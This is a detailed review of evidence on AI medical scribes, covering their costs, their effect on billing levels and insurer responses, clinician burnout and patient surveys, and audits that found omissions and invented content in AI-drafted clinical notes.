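The two sides disagree partly about what is scarce. If a clinic has a long waiting list and its visits are already long enough, another appointment is a good use of 28 minutes. If its doctors are rushing through 15-minute visits and leaving the profession, adding visits could make both problems worse. A national average can't show whether a particular clinic should add visits, but the editorial's concern about cost can be tested with figures.

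### What a licence costs and what the visits bring in

Hannah Neprash, a health economist at the University of Minnesota, expects some organisations to press clinicians for more visits to recover the cost of a scribe, which she puts at $300 to $500 per user a month in NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*. A blog post co-written by Renard (2026) gives a lower range of $100 to $300 a month. Prices for the cheapest scribes are falling, and Doximity offers a basic one free to US physicians.

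The table compares three estimates of the extra revenue with Neprash's range. The first two use Medicare's payment rates. The third comes from the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), which cites a KLAS Research report on customers of the scribe vendor Suki.

| Source of the estimate | Extra revenue per clinician a month | Share of a $300 licence | Share of a $500 licence |
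|---|---|---|---|
| Five academic systems | $167 | 56% | 33% |
| UCSF | $254 | 85% | 51% |
| One health system using Suki | $1,004 | 335% | 201% |

Holmgren and colleagues' annual figure of $3,044 is based on the assumption that a physician earns the extra 1.81 RVUs in all 52 weeks of the year. A physician who works 46 weeks would bring in about $2,700 extra. Private insurers usually pay more than Medicare, so the revenue could be higher. Rotenstein and colleagues call their estimate a conservative lower bound. The profit would be smaller than the revenue because an additional visit also uses rooms, supplies and staff.

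The $1,004 is six times the five-site estimate. It comes from one health system whose results a vendor uses to sell its product, and vendors rarely advertise disappointing results. The Peterson Health Technology Institute reports that among this system's established patients, level 4 visits rose 7% and level 5 visits rose 5%, so most of the money seems to come from higher billing levels.

Rotenstein and colleagues' figures show how hard it is to cover the cost of a licence with extra visits alone. An additional 0.49 visits a week is about 2.1 a month, so the $167 in added monthly revenue is about $79 per extra visit. That is within the range Medicare pays for an ordinary office visit, so the extra visits could account for all the added revenue, with none from higher billing levels. At $79 a visit, a clinician would need 0.9 extra visits a week to pay for a $300 monthly licence and 1.5 to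 pay for a $500 one.

The scribe frees only 0.94 of an appointment slot a week. At $300, the clinic would have to fill nearly every freed minute with another patient, leaving almost no time for longer visits, messages or finishing work earlier. At $500, clinicians would have to work longer than before. This supports the editorial's warning that if extra visits have to pay for the software, neither current patients nor clinicians get any of the freed time.

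The five academic systems did not go that far, but executives are asking for a financial return. Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?* (2026) quotes a KLAS research director describing hospital leaders who say their clinicians love the tools, "But I need to see the money." In March 2025, Axios' *Early evidence shows AI scribes reduce burnout, but without financial improvement* (2025) reported that scribes were not yet saving practices money. A few months later, Ambience told investors that its product improved hospitals' revenue. When extra visits don't cover the licence, billing at higher levels is the obvious other way to pay for it.

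### The same visit at a higher level

According to Advisory Board, the chief medical information officer for clinics at FMOL Health told journalists that a scribe raises billing levels because tired clinicians often write only enough to justify a level 3 visit. A fuller note may show that the work met the standard for level 4 or 5. Some products also suggest codes the clinician would not have thought to add.

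Whether the higher bill is correct depends on the visit. Suppose a patient comes in with knee pain, and the doctor also changes the doses of her diabetes and blood pressure medicines. If the doctor is hurried and writes up only the knee, the clinic bills level 3. If a scribe's note covers all three problems, the clinic bills level 4. The care is the same in both cases, and the level 3 bill is too low.

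Now suppose the patient only mentions her blood pressure in passing and the doctor does nothing about it, but the draft lists it as a problem the doctor assessed. A level 4 bill based on that note would be too high. An insurer's claims data would look the same in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires comparing the note with the recording, which the network in Aslim and colleagues' study deletes after 30 days.

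Economists call both cases a rise in coding intensity because the clinic bills more for similar patients. Only the second is upcoding, which means billing for more than the care justifies. Aslim and colleagues say the increase they found in high-level visits reflects care that physicians delivered, not coding intensity. Their explanation, that the software records visits more completely, is reasonable, but they did not audit notes or bills to test it.

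Paige Nong and Neprash examined the billing problem in a policy analysis for *JAMA Health Forum* in January 2026. Becker's Physician Leadership quotes their concern that extra documentation may be "simply justifying a more lucrative service code for an otherwise identical office visit". Neprash also says that a preventive check-up often costs the patient nothing, but the scribe's note could cause it to be billed as a visit about a medical problem, and the patient may learn of the change only when a bill arrives. Nong and Neprash present these as risks and do not estimate how often they occur.

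#### What the billing data show so far

*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, by the health data company Trilliant Health, examines insurance claims from six large health systems that had announced the use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new patients.

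Most of that period came before AI scribes were common, and the analysts did not compare the six systems with others. The rules for choosing a visit level also changed in 2021, and clinicians now rely mainly on the difficulty of their decisions or the total time spent. Trilliant's earlier research found that across physician offices, the share of established-patient visits billed at level 4 rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. Because billing levels were rising broadly, the six systems' figures can't show how much the scribes added.

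Billing can drift upward without a conspiracy if several hospitals buy software that suggests higher codes and busy physicians accept the suggestions. Trilliant's analysts overlook this possibility when they say they think fraud is an unlikely explanation because it would take a conspiracy between vendors or among physicians at unrelated systems. They are right that recordings would make it possible to audit the bills, provided hospitals keep the recordings.

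Insurers have published stronger evidence of overbilling, but for hospital admissions. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, analysed Blue Cross Blue Shield claims from April 2022 to March 2025. Hospitals receive more for an admission with complications, so the researchers checked whether treatment had increased along with the diagnoses. At the maternity hospitals where coding of anaemia after childbirth grew fastest, the share of admissions with that diagnosis rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while blood transfusions, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%.

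There are innocent explanations for part of this. Doctors can treat milder anaemia without a transfusion. The other hospitals coded anaemia in 7.9% of maternity admissions and these hospitals started at about half that rate, so some of the increase may have been catching up. But they ended well above the others, whose rate had barely moved. One Blue Cross plan then audited maternity cases at a hospital system with unusually fast growth and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. That is good evidence of overbilling at that system, though an insurer has an interest in finding it.

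The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* attributes up to $2.3 billion of spending to more aggressive, AI-enabled coding, of which $1.67 billion was for outpatients. The study provides little evidence about AI scribes in clinics. The researchers did not know which hospitals used AI, and they suspect software that searches records for billable diagnoses as well as scribes. Emerson (2026), in *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war*, reports a newer Blue Cross estimate of $942 million through 2025. The two estimates may cover different claims, but neither separates the effect of scribes from that of other software.

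In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association attributes the increase to an ageing population, more chronic disease and changes in coding rules, and calls the accusations against AI tools unsubstantiated. These causes could explain a gradual national trend, but not why physicians at UCSF billed more per visit after getting a scribe, compared with colleagues in the same weeks and after adjustment for patients' illnesses. The association also points out that insurers have been accused of inflating diagnoses themselves, since the government pays private Medicare plans more for sicker members. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that hospitals bill accurately.

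The two sides may be closer in private. Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, said that investors, insurers and providers at its January 2026 workshop all accepted that scribes were raising coding intensity. Axios reported in April 2026 that there was not yet good data for 2025 to support this. Their agreement is some evidence, but they could see that bills were rising without knowing how much of the increase was justified.

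The best evidence on scribes is still the UCSF result, a rise of 0.04 RVUs per visit. It suggests that scribes raise billing levels a little, at least among physicians who choose to use them. In Wisconsin's trial, professional coders found that billed diagnoses matched the notes better when a scribe had drafted them. This is some reassurance about accuracy, but the coders did not check visit levels, and a bill can match a note that misdescribes the visit. Nong is co-leading a nationwide study of how scribes affect spending, which the University of Minnesota scheduled for completion in December 2026.

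### How insurers are responding

Some insurers have acted before better evidence is available. In October 2025, Cigna began automatically paying many level 4 and 5 visits one level lower unless the documentation clearly supports the higher level (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025, *Policy brief*). An Aetna plan has applied similar reviews. Advisory Board puts the average difference at $50 a visit.

At that price, insurers could cancel the financial gain from a scribe by lowering a few visits a month by one billing level. Just over three visits would offset the five-site estimate of $167 a month. A clinician in that study saw about 116 patients a month, so that is fewer than 3% of visits. Offsetting UCSF's larger estimate would take five visits a month.

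The hospital association objects that insurers often use algorithms to lower payments without reading the notes, and that providers must then appeal to be paid for care they have already given. The Peterson Health Technology Institute reports that several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn such policies after opposition from providers and scrutiny from state regulators. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana have introduced bills to restrict insurers' use of AI to lower payments in this way.

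LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that companies selling the billing tools blame the billing system instead of AI. The companies have a point, because a system that pays more for longer notes will reward any software that writes them, but they also profit from that system.

Automatic cuts affect clinicians whether or not they have a scribe. A solo doctor who has always written long, accurate notes by hand can lose $50 on a visit because an algorithm treats bills as inflated. Clinicians without a scribe are often the least able to afford the loss. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, lists cost and the need for technical support among the reasons small practices and under-resourced hospitals may not have one. Dai and colleagues warn that late adopters could miss the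 temporary gain and then be paid the lower rates that insurers set in response to everyone else's gains.

Employers and patients may pay too. The consultancy PwC expects the cost of treating the same patient under employer insurance to rise 9% in 2027, according to DHInsights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026), which describes AI coding tools as the fastest-rising cost driver. The forecast reflects insurers' expectations, which they use to set premiums, so premiums could rise before anyone has measured how scribes affect spending.

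### Where clinicians earn nothing extra for another visit

Most of this evidence comes from American health systems that receive a fee for each service, so an extra visit or a higher billing level immediately brings in more money. A physician with a wRVU bonus who saves 28 minutes a week also earns more by seeing another patient than by going home earlier.

In other arrangements, known as capitation, an insurer or health system receives a fixed sum per patient. An extra visit uses staff time and brings in no extra money. But in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people, the sum rises with the number and severity of diagnoses on record. Dai and colleagues explain that a scribe therefore raises revenue by capturing more diagnoses rather than by adding visits. They cite an analysis published by Abridge in which Riverside Health in Virginia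 recorded 14% more of the relevant diagnoses per visit, alongside 11% more wRVUs. The plan receives the extra money first, and clinicians benefit only if their contract gives them a share.

The incentive to use freed time for more visits should be weaker under capitation, but none of these researchers compared the same scribe under the two forms of payment. Salaried doctors won't necessarily spend the time on longer visits either. NHS hospital doctors earn salaries, and at St George's Hospital in London the number of patients per emergency shift still rose after doctors began using the scribe. Emergency departments have patients waiting to be seen, but a salaried GP with a fixed list of appointments may be freer to let a visit run on or to finish on time, as long as the manager who draws up the list doesn't shorten the slots.

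## Surveys and interviews: what clinicians and patients report

An AI scribe that brings in too little revenue to cover its licence may still be worth buying if it keeps clinicians from burning out and leaving. Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, cite an average cost of $800,000 to $1.3 million for each physician an employer loses. At $300 a month per licence, the lower figure would pay for a year of licences for about 220 physicians.

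Clinicians report much less burnout after they start using scribe software, and most think it saves them time. But many never answered the surveys, and physicians' estimates of the time they save match the EHR logs poorly. Patients mostly accept the software, and their ratings of their visits change little.

### Burnout before and after

*Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* (You, Dbouk and colleagues, 2025) reports on pilot programmes at Mass General Brigham and at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The pilots enrolled 1,430 clinicians in total, but far fewer answered the surveys both before and after. Mass General Brigham used the same fulfilment and burnout questionnaire as the Wisconsin trial, and the researchers counted clinicians as burned out if their average score was above 1.33 on its scale of 0 to 4.

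Olson and colleagues pooled surveys from six health systems whose clinicians tried Abridge for 30 days in 2024. They measured burnout with a single question and classed anyone who reported at least beginning to burn out as burned out. One system did not ask the question, so the burnout result comes from 186 clinicians at the other five.

| Site and time with the scribe | Enrolled | Answered before and after | Burned out, before → after |
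|---|---|---|---|
| Mass General Brigham, 42 days | 873 | 265 (30%) | 50.6% → 29.4% |
| Mass General Brigham, 84 days | 873 | 192 (22%) | 52.6% → 30.7% |
| Emory, 60 days | 557 | 62 (11%) | no burnout question |
| Six health systems, 30 days | 451 | 272 (60%) | 51.9% → 38.8% |

Emory asked how documentation affected clinicians' well-being. One of the 62 called the effect positive before the pilot, and 20 did afterwards.

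Olson and colleagues also report their result as 74% lower odds of burnout, which is the change in odds for an individual clinician in their statistical model. The share of clinicians with burnout fell by a quarter.

The survey at Mass General Brigham gives little evidence that scribes keep clinicians from leaving. After 84 days, 26.6% intended to leave, compared with 28.3% before, a difference that could easily be chance. The share who felt professionally fulfilled rose from 29.7% to 34.9%, which could also be chance. Three months may be too short to change career plans, but hospitals can't yet count on savings from lower turnover.

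Clinicians in the six systems reported spending 54 fewer minutes a week on notes outside clinic hours. They were slightly more willing to fit in an urgent patient, but the number of extra patients they thought they could see did not change.

### Who answers the surveys

Clinicians who like a new tool may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. At Mass General Brigham, 192 of 873 clinicians responded, and the number of respondents with burnout fell from 101 to 59 over 84 days, a drop of 21.9 percentage points. If burnout did not change among the 681 who did not respond, the drop across all 873 would be 4.8 points. That assumption is pessimistic, but the survey can't rule it out.

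The bias could also run the other way, because exhausted clinicians may skip surveys. You and colleagues found that respondents resembled the whole group in experience, role and workload, although Emory's respondents included far more surgeons. They could not check whether nonrespondents had found the scribe useful, and they describe their results as a possible best case. Record-keeping was part of the problem at Emory, where 117 clinicians answered the second survey but the researchers could match only 62 of them to their earlier answers.

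These results would be biased even if everyone had answered, because people who volunteer to use a scribe usually expect it to help. Neither study had a control group of volunteers still waiting for the tool, so neither could measure how much burnout would have fallen without it.

The six-system survey also made it easy to give a favourable answer. The follow-up questions began "With Abridge", and Abridge sent the surveys at five of the six systems. Clinicians did not answer anonymously, and local project teams reminded them to respond. The two researchers who analysed the data received no money from the company, but that doesn't remove any bias already in the answers.

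In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK GPs, 80% of 141 current users said scribe software reduced their documentation time and 70% said it reduced their mental workload during consultations. These percentages leave out GPs who had stopped using a scribe, so they are weak evidence of how one would suit the average GP.

Practitioners in the Wisconsin trial completed 99.7% of their surveys. Afshar and Baumann report that the share with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, about as much as burnout fell at Mass General Brigham. Missing answers are therefore unlikely to explain all the reported relief, though the Wisconsin practitioners had agreed in advance to use the tool.

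Results vary a lot between hospitals. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* combined studies of burnout in two separate pools. In both, the prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, included no effect. A hospital that buys an AI scribe could reasonably hope for less burnout but may not see it.

### Feeling faster and being faster

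Hospitals could measure time savings with surveys alone if clinicians judged their own savings accurately. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (Adler-Milstein et al., 2026) studied 310 UCSF physicians who started using Ambience's scribe between December 2024 and February 2025, and compared their survey answers with their EHR logs. In the survey, about 90 days later, 252 of them (81%) answered a question about how the scribe affected their documentation time.

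Most physicians (86.5%) said the scribe reduced the time they spent writing notes, 9.5% saw no difference and ten said notes took longer. Logged note-writing time also fell, from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour. This drop of 39 minutes per eight scheduled hours is more than twice the five-site estimate, but the study had no comparison group.

Physicians' impressions of time saved were not a reliable guide to the time they actually saved. In the study's model, a physician whose logged time had not changed had a 31% chance of saying that the scribe "significantly" reduced it. For a physician who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour, nearly all of the average baseline time, the chance was 43%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

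The study could have missed a weak link between perceived and real savings. Almost everyone gave a favourable answer, so responses varied little, and the researchers excluded the ten physicians who reported an increase because there were too few to analyse. A strong link would probably still have appeared.

Physicians who had been spending the longest on notes got most of the actual time savings. On average, using the scribe in another 10% of visits cut note-writing by half a minute per scheduled hour. A rough calculation from the study's coefficients gives a cut of about 0.8 minutes for a physician who had been spending ten minutes more per hour on notes than average, and about 0.2 minutes for one who had been spending ten minutes less. The study did not clearly show that the slower physicians also saved more time on work outside clinic hours.

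If managers add patients to the schedules of all physicians who report saving time, some of those physicians will have to see more patients without having gained any time. Adler-Milstein and colleagues warn that this could cancel the improvement in well-being.

Interviews have the same weakness as surveys. After the Wisconsin trial, the researchers interviewed ten practitioners who used the scribe for most or nearly all of their visits. Seven were very positive, and three had mixed but improving experiences. They described work outside work as "rare" since getting the scribe, but the trial's logs, without the extreme values, showed it falling by only about 11 minutes a day, which could be chance. Nearly all said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if UW Health took the software away. That is a stronger reaction than the Mass General Brigham survey would suggest, but these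 were ten committed users.

Leaders can also overstate the change. Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology* quotes Rebecca Mishuris, chief medical information officer at Mass General Brigham and a senior author of the survey study, saying that physicians "have their nights and weekends back". The five-site log study found a significant fall in after-hours work only when the researchers left out certain sites, including hers, which suggests that after-hours work changed less there than elsewhere.

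### Why relief can exceed the minutes saved

Clinicians may feel better because they no longer divide their attention between the patient and the note. Lisa Rotenstein, who led the five-site study, gives this explanation in TechTarget's *AI scribes deliver modest time savings, but still boost clinician experience*, saying she can look at and listen to her patients without worrying that she is missing a detail. In the six-system survey, clinicians' rating of their ability to give undivided attention rose from 6.5 to 8.6 out of 10. The Singapore observers also measured more eye contact, so the change in attention is probably real. It is less clear whether this change reduces burnout. Olson and colleagues asked the same clinicians about both but do not report whether those whose attention ratings rose most also had the largest fall in burnout.

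Unfinished notes may burden clinicians beyond the time it takes to complete them. A surgeon at Mass General Brigham described editing a draft as a nuisance but "somewhat mindless work", while writing a note from scratch hours after the visit took real thought. By the afternoon, the surgeon was tired and the charts had piled up. Having a draft ready for each patient may make the evening feel lighter, even if finishing the notes takes almost as long. None of these researchers tested this directly, for example by comparing the number of notes still open at the end of a clinic with clinicians' stress.

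There is better evidence that scribes reduce mental effort. In the UCLA trial, physicians' scores on a task-load questionnaire fell by 39.9 points with DAX and 31.7 with Nabla. DAX had barely changed time in notes, so time savings can't explain the relief. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, an interview study, physicians also praised the effect on mental demands and work-life balance, but complained about the length and style of the drafts and how much editing they needed.

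Not everyone feels this relief. A lung specialist at Mass General Brigham found the scribe added one to two hours a day to note-writing, and a psychiatrist at Emory said it summarized visits of up to two hours in only a few sentences.

Expectation could also produce some of the improvement, as it could in the randomised trials. If so, the benefit might fade as the novelty wears off. In an exploratory analysis, Afshar and Baumann found no sign that the effect on burnout or fulfilment changed over the course of the Wisconsin trial. This is evidence against a short burst of enthusiasm, but clinicians' answers could still reflect longer-lasting expectations or a wish to keep a tool that the hospital might withdraw.

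### What patients report

Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026), in *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, surveyed patients at Stanford after visits with an AI scribe between May and July 2025. Of the 2,202 who responded, 70.1% found the scribe helpful, 73.6% wanted their clinician to use it again and 18.9% did not.

The researchers don't know how many patients received the survey, so they could not calculate a response rate. Nearly 60% of respondents were 70 or older, and patients who had refused the recording were not eligible. The survey also had no questions about communication with the clinician, so it shows that patients accept the software but not that their visits improved.

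Comparing visits with and without a scribe is more informative. Patel, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Listening Technology on the Patient Experience*, analysed surveys from 8,120 Emory patients on six aspects of their visit. Patients whose clinician used a scribe were slightly more satisfied with how much time they had with them (odds ratio 1.13, interval 1.01 to 1.26). If 80% of patients gave the top rating without a scribe, about 82% would with one. Ratings of communication, attention, the overall interaction, understanding of health information and the after-visit summary did not differ detectably.

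Of the results in these surveys, the time result comes closest to measuring whether patients got time back, but it is weak evidence. If the six questions were independent and there were no real effect, the chance of at least one result being significant at the usual 5% level would be about one in four. Patients were also judging how long the visit felt, and Patel and colleagues did not time it.

Other comparisons also found small gains on some questions and none on others. *Ambient AI Documentation and Patient Satisfaction in Outpatient Care* (Davis, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tracked patient ratings of 49 clinicians at the University of Rochester before and after they started using DAX. The score for clinicians' concern about patients' questions or worries rose from 94.3 to 96.2 out of 100. The overall rating and the likelihood of recommending the clinician did not change significantly.

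Scores this high leave little room to improve, and the study had no comparison group. Scores also rose more among clinicians who used DAX in no more than half of their visits (3.2 points) than among heavier users (1.8 points), the opposite of what one would expect if the software caused the increase. The lighter users started with lower scores, so some of their gain may have been a return to normal.

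In a network of emergency departments, 82.0% of patients gave the top score for listening when the clinician used a scribe, compared with 76.6% when the clinician did not, according to *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*. The two groups of patients were about equally likely to recommend the department. Crowding and staffing also affect these scores, and clinicians on quieter shifts may find it easier both to listen and to start a recording. Patient satisfaction did not change in the one medical group studied in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*.

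Interview findings are more positive. The Wisconsin team interviewed 20 patients of clinicians in the trial. The patients described the clinicians as more present and attentive, and said they explained things more clearly and asked more open-ended questions. Some conversations went beyond the original reason for the visit. If these accounts are typical, patients benefit from the scribe even without a longer visit. But the team recruited the 20 by inviting 856 patients through the hospital's online portal, and interviewed them over Zoom, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most patients. Most of the Dutch patients van Linschoten and colleagues interviewed had noticed no difference.

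Random assignment would help separate the scribe's effect from differences between clinicians, and UCLA has the data to do this. ISRCTN's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026), the registry entry for the analysis, describes a plan to link routine patient surveys to the 238 physicians in the UCLA trial. The main outcome is a score from 0 to 100 based on whether the physician explained things clearly, listened carefully, showed respect and spent enough time with the patient. The researchers will also analyse each question separately, including the one about time. The entry lists a protocol but no results, and none appear to have been published by early December 2026.

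When the results come out, a small effect will be hard to interpret because the analysis, like the trial's, is by intention to treat, and physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits. If using a scribe raised a visit's score by three points, those physicians' average would rise by only about one.

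## Audits of AI-drafted notes: errors, omissions and inventions

An AI scribe saves time only if its drafts need little correction, and clinicians can't tell whether a draft does without reading it. Researchers who compared drafts with what was said in the visit found errors from every product they tested, most often omissions. Between about 5% and 70% of drafts contained an error, depending on the audit, largely because researchers counted different things. Clinicians' own notes contain errors too, but AI drafts had more inventions in one direct comparison and lower quality scores in another.

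### Kinds of error

An omission is relevant content from the consultation that is missing from the note. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, give the example of a note that leaves out a patient's mention of getting up at night to urinate. Some omissions are more dangerous. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, describe a visit in which the patient answered a question about allergies, but the draft recorded a new prescription and no allergy status.

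A hallucination, which some audits call an addition or a fabrication, is content that nothing in the consultation supports. Draper and colleagues give the example of a note that records "no chest pain" when nobody had mentioned chest pain. The next doctor to read it will assume that somebody asked. Fox and colleagues found a draft that named a patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug, because the real name was inaudible in the recording. Two of the three products they tested also wrote physical examination findings for telephone consultations, including one in which the doctor had said aloud that an examination was impossible.

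Wrong output means the subject came up but the note records it incorrectly. One doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the draft recorded 500 mg four times a day, half the intended maximum. Another draft replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an allergy tablet.

AI-drafted notes can contain accurate text that is irrelevant or in the wrong section. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, cite a draft that described steroid injections at length, though they had no bearing on the visit. A colleague who checks only the medication list will miss a drug recorded under social history.

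Fox and colleagues found an error that did not fit the published categories. A clinician proposed a thumb spica, a type of splint, then immediately said, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". The draft read "Thumb spica applied". The software took the splint from the conversation but recorded a withdrawn plan as care the patient received. Two products made this mistake, both with the same consultation, so the audit can't show how common it is. Doctors often change their minds mid-sentence about doses and tests too, so the same error could happen with a drug.

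### Tests with scripts and recordings

Auditors need an exact record of the conversation to judge a draft, so most use simulated visits. Biro and colleagues made scripts from recordings of 11 real outpatient visits. A resident physician read the doctor's part and a researcher read the patient's while one of two commercial AI scribes listened. Two residents read each script with each product, which produced 44 drafts. The residents then looked for errors in the drafts, and two reviewers sorted the errors by type.

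An audit of 44 AI-drafted notes found 127 errors in 31 of them (70%), an average of 2.9 across all 44. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's, while misplaced text made up 6% and 25%. Although the two products made nearly the same number of errors, their drafts may need different kinds of checking.

Biro and colleagues point out that omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch. A clinician can recognise a wrong drug name on the screen, but has to remember the conversation to notice that something is missing. This gets harder if the clinician sees several more patients before reviewing the draft.

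Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, tested four commercial scribes and a free one. Each scribe ran on a phone in a quiet room while the researchers played recordings of 14 simulated visits. Clinical experts had listed the facts a good note on each visit should contain, and the researchers checked every draft against the list.

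On average, 26.3% of these facts were missing or wrong, and omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. The free product raised the average, with 46.1% of the facts missing or wrong. The commercial products' error rates ranged from 16.7% to 23.3% and averaged 21.3%.

All five products captured 36% of the facts correctly, all five missed or garbled 4%, and only some captured the other 60% correctly. Most of the missing facts were therefore audible and clear enough for at least one product to record.

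The four products that produced transcripts made an average of 13.9 meaningful transcription errors per visit, but only about a fifth of those reached the note. The language model that writes the note can probably work out some misheard words from context. But many of the medication errors appeared to begin with a misheard drug name.

Two clinicians rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. Drafts contained an average of 3.0 errors that could cause moderate or severe harm. Thirteen errors could have caused severe or fatal harm, and nine of those involved omissions. Two products left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. The only error the clinicians rated as possibly fatal came from the free product. The doctor in the recording had ordered immediate hospital admission and an antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia and sepsis, but the draft said the hospital would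 consider admission and antibiotics would start only if infection was confirmed.

Draper and colleagues tested seven products sold in the UK on eight consultations performed by actors. Omissions accounted for 83.8% of errors, factual mistakes for 8.3% and hallucinations for 7.8%. Four doctors rated the severity of each error and judged 18.8% of hallucinations serious, but only 5.3% of omissions. Omissions were so common, however, that they still made up 60% of serious errors, so a clinician who checks only for hallucinations would miss most serious errors.

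The number of errors varied widely by type of visit. The median draft had no errors for a headache consultation, in which the doctor gave a clear diagnosis and plan, and five for a rash whose cause was uncertain. Each product wrote notes of about the same length whether the visit lasted five minutes or eleven, which suggests that each has a set target length. Longer notes did not contain significantly fewer errors.

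Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) reported more favourable results in a Canadian comparison, *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*. They rated the notes of six primary care AI scribes as good to excellent, but still found persistent omissions and concluded that physicians need to review and edit the drafts.

### Ontario's purchasing test

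Before approving any AI scribe vendors, Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, sent every candidate the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes the evaluators' written comments on the 20 approved vendors.

| Problem in the notes | Approved vendors |
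|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Invented findings or suggestions for treatment | 9 of 20 |
| Missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one recording | 17 of 20 |
| Missed such details in both recordings | 6 of 20 |

All 20 vendors had at least one of these problems. The inventions included referrals for therapy and orders for blood tests that nobody had mentioned. One note included "no masses found", although the recording contained no such finding.

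The vendors won approval anyway because accuracy counted for only 4% of the score, while a business presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Accuracy had no minimum mark, so a vendor could have scored zero on it and still passed.

Two recordings are too few to estimate how often any one product makes mistakes. The test was also easier than a real clinic in one respect, because vendors produced the notes on their own premises and could have run the recordings several times and chosen the best result, though they signed statements that they had not edited the notes. The Auditor General recommends live demonstrations.

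The minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, replied that the hallucinations occurred while the province was reviewing the scribes, not while doctors were using them, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The test did not involve real patients, but the province approved the products that made these errors, and Ontario's doctors can now buy them.

### Real visits at UC Davis

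In a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked them to rate a sample of drafts from their own visits. They reported any omissions, hallucinations, bias or "accidental inclusions" (things that came up in the visit but that the draft misattributed or should have left out), and rated each problem from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected.

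| Problem | Share of 356 drafts | Share with a serious case (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Hallucination | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Accidental inclusion | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had a serious error, which Taylor and colleagues report as 94.7% of notes being free of significant errors. One of the 19 told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which the physician had not proposed. Another said that the patient had diabetes. If the same rate applied to all 7,545 drafts, physicians would have needed to catch serious errors in about 400 of them in two months.

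The true rate could be higher or lower. Physicians rated drafts from their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later, and could easily have forgotten the same details the draft left out. They were early volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested. But they knew the patient and what they had meant to do, which an outside reviewer working from a transcript would not.

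Errors also reach patients' records in ordinary use, not only in simulations. Physicians in the UCLA trial found that both scribes still produced clinically significant inaccuracies (Cheng, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*). The patient watchdog Healthwatch England found scribes getting drug names and diagnoses wrong (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). Neither report gives an error rate.

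### Three products in mid-2026

Fox and colleagues carried out the most recent large audit, using drafts collected in June and August 2026. They ran 142 simulated consultations through three commercial scribes. The researchers wrote 40 of the consultations and took the rest from existing recordings or transcripts of British and American visits. One product produced two versions of each note, so the audit covered 565 drafts.

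AI models did the searching and most of the checking. One model read each draft 12 times, 11 times to look for a particular kind of mistake and once to look for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to review. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled any disagreement. Only 618 remained. They amount to roughly 265 distinct errors, because several searches often found the same mistake.

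Of the 565 drafts, 177 (31.3%, interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one confirmed error. The rate was 21.3% for one product, 40.4% for another and 42.3% for the third. These rates are not a fair basis for ranking the products, because the one with the lowest rate received written transcripts while the other two received audio.

The researchers graded 476 of the 617 confirmed errors as serious, meaning likely to affect a patient's treatment or safety, but the review process had already removed most minor errors. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, and the draft listed an aspirin allergy. A doctor who trusted that note could withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

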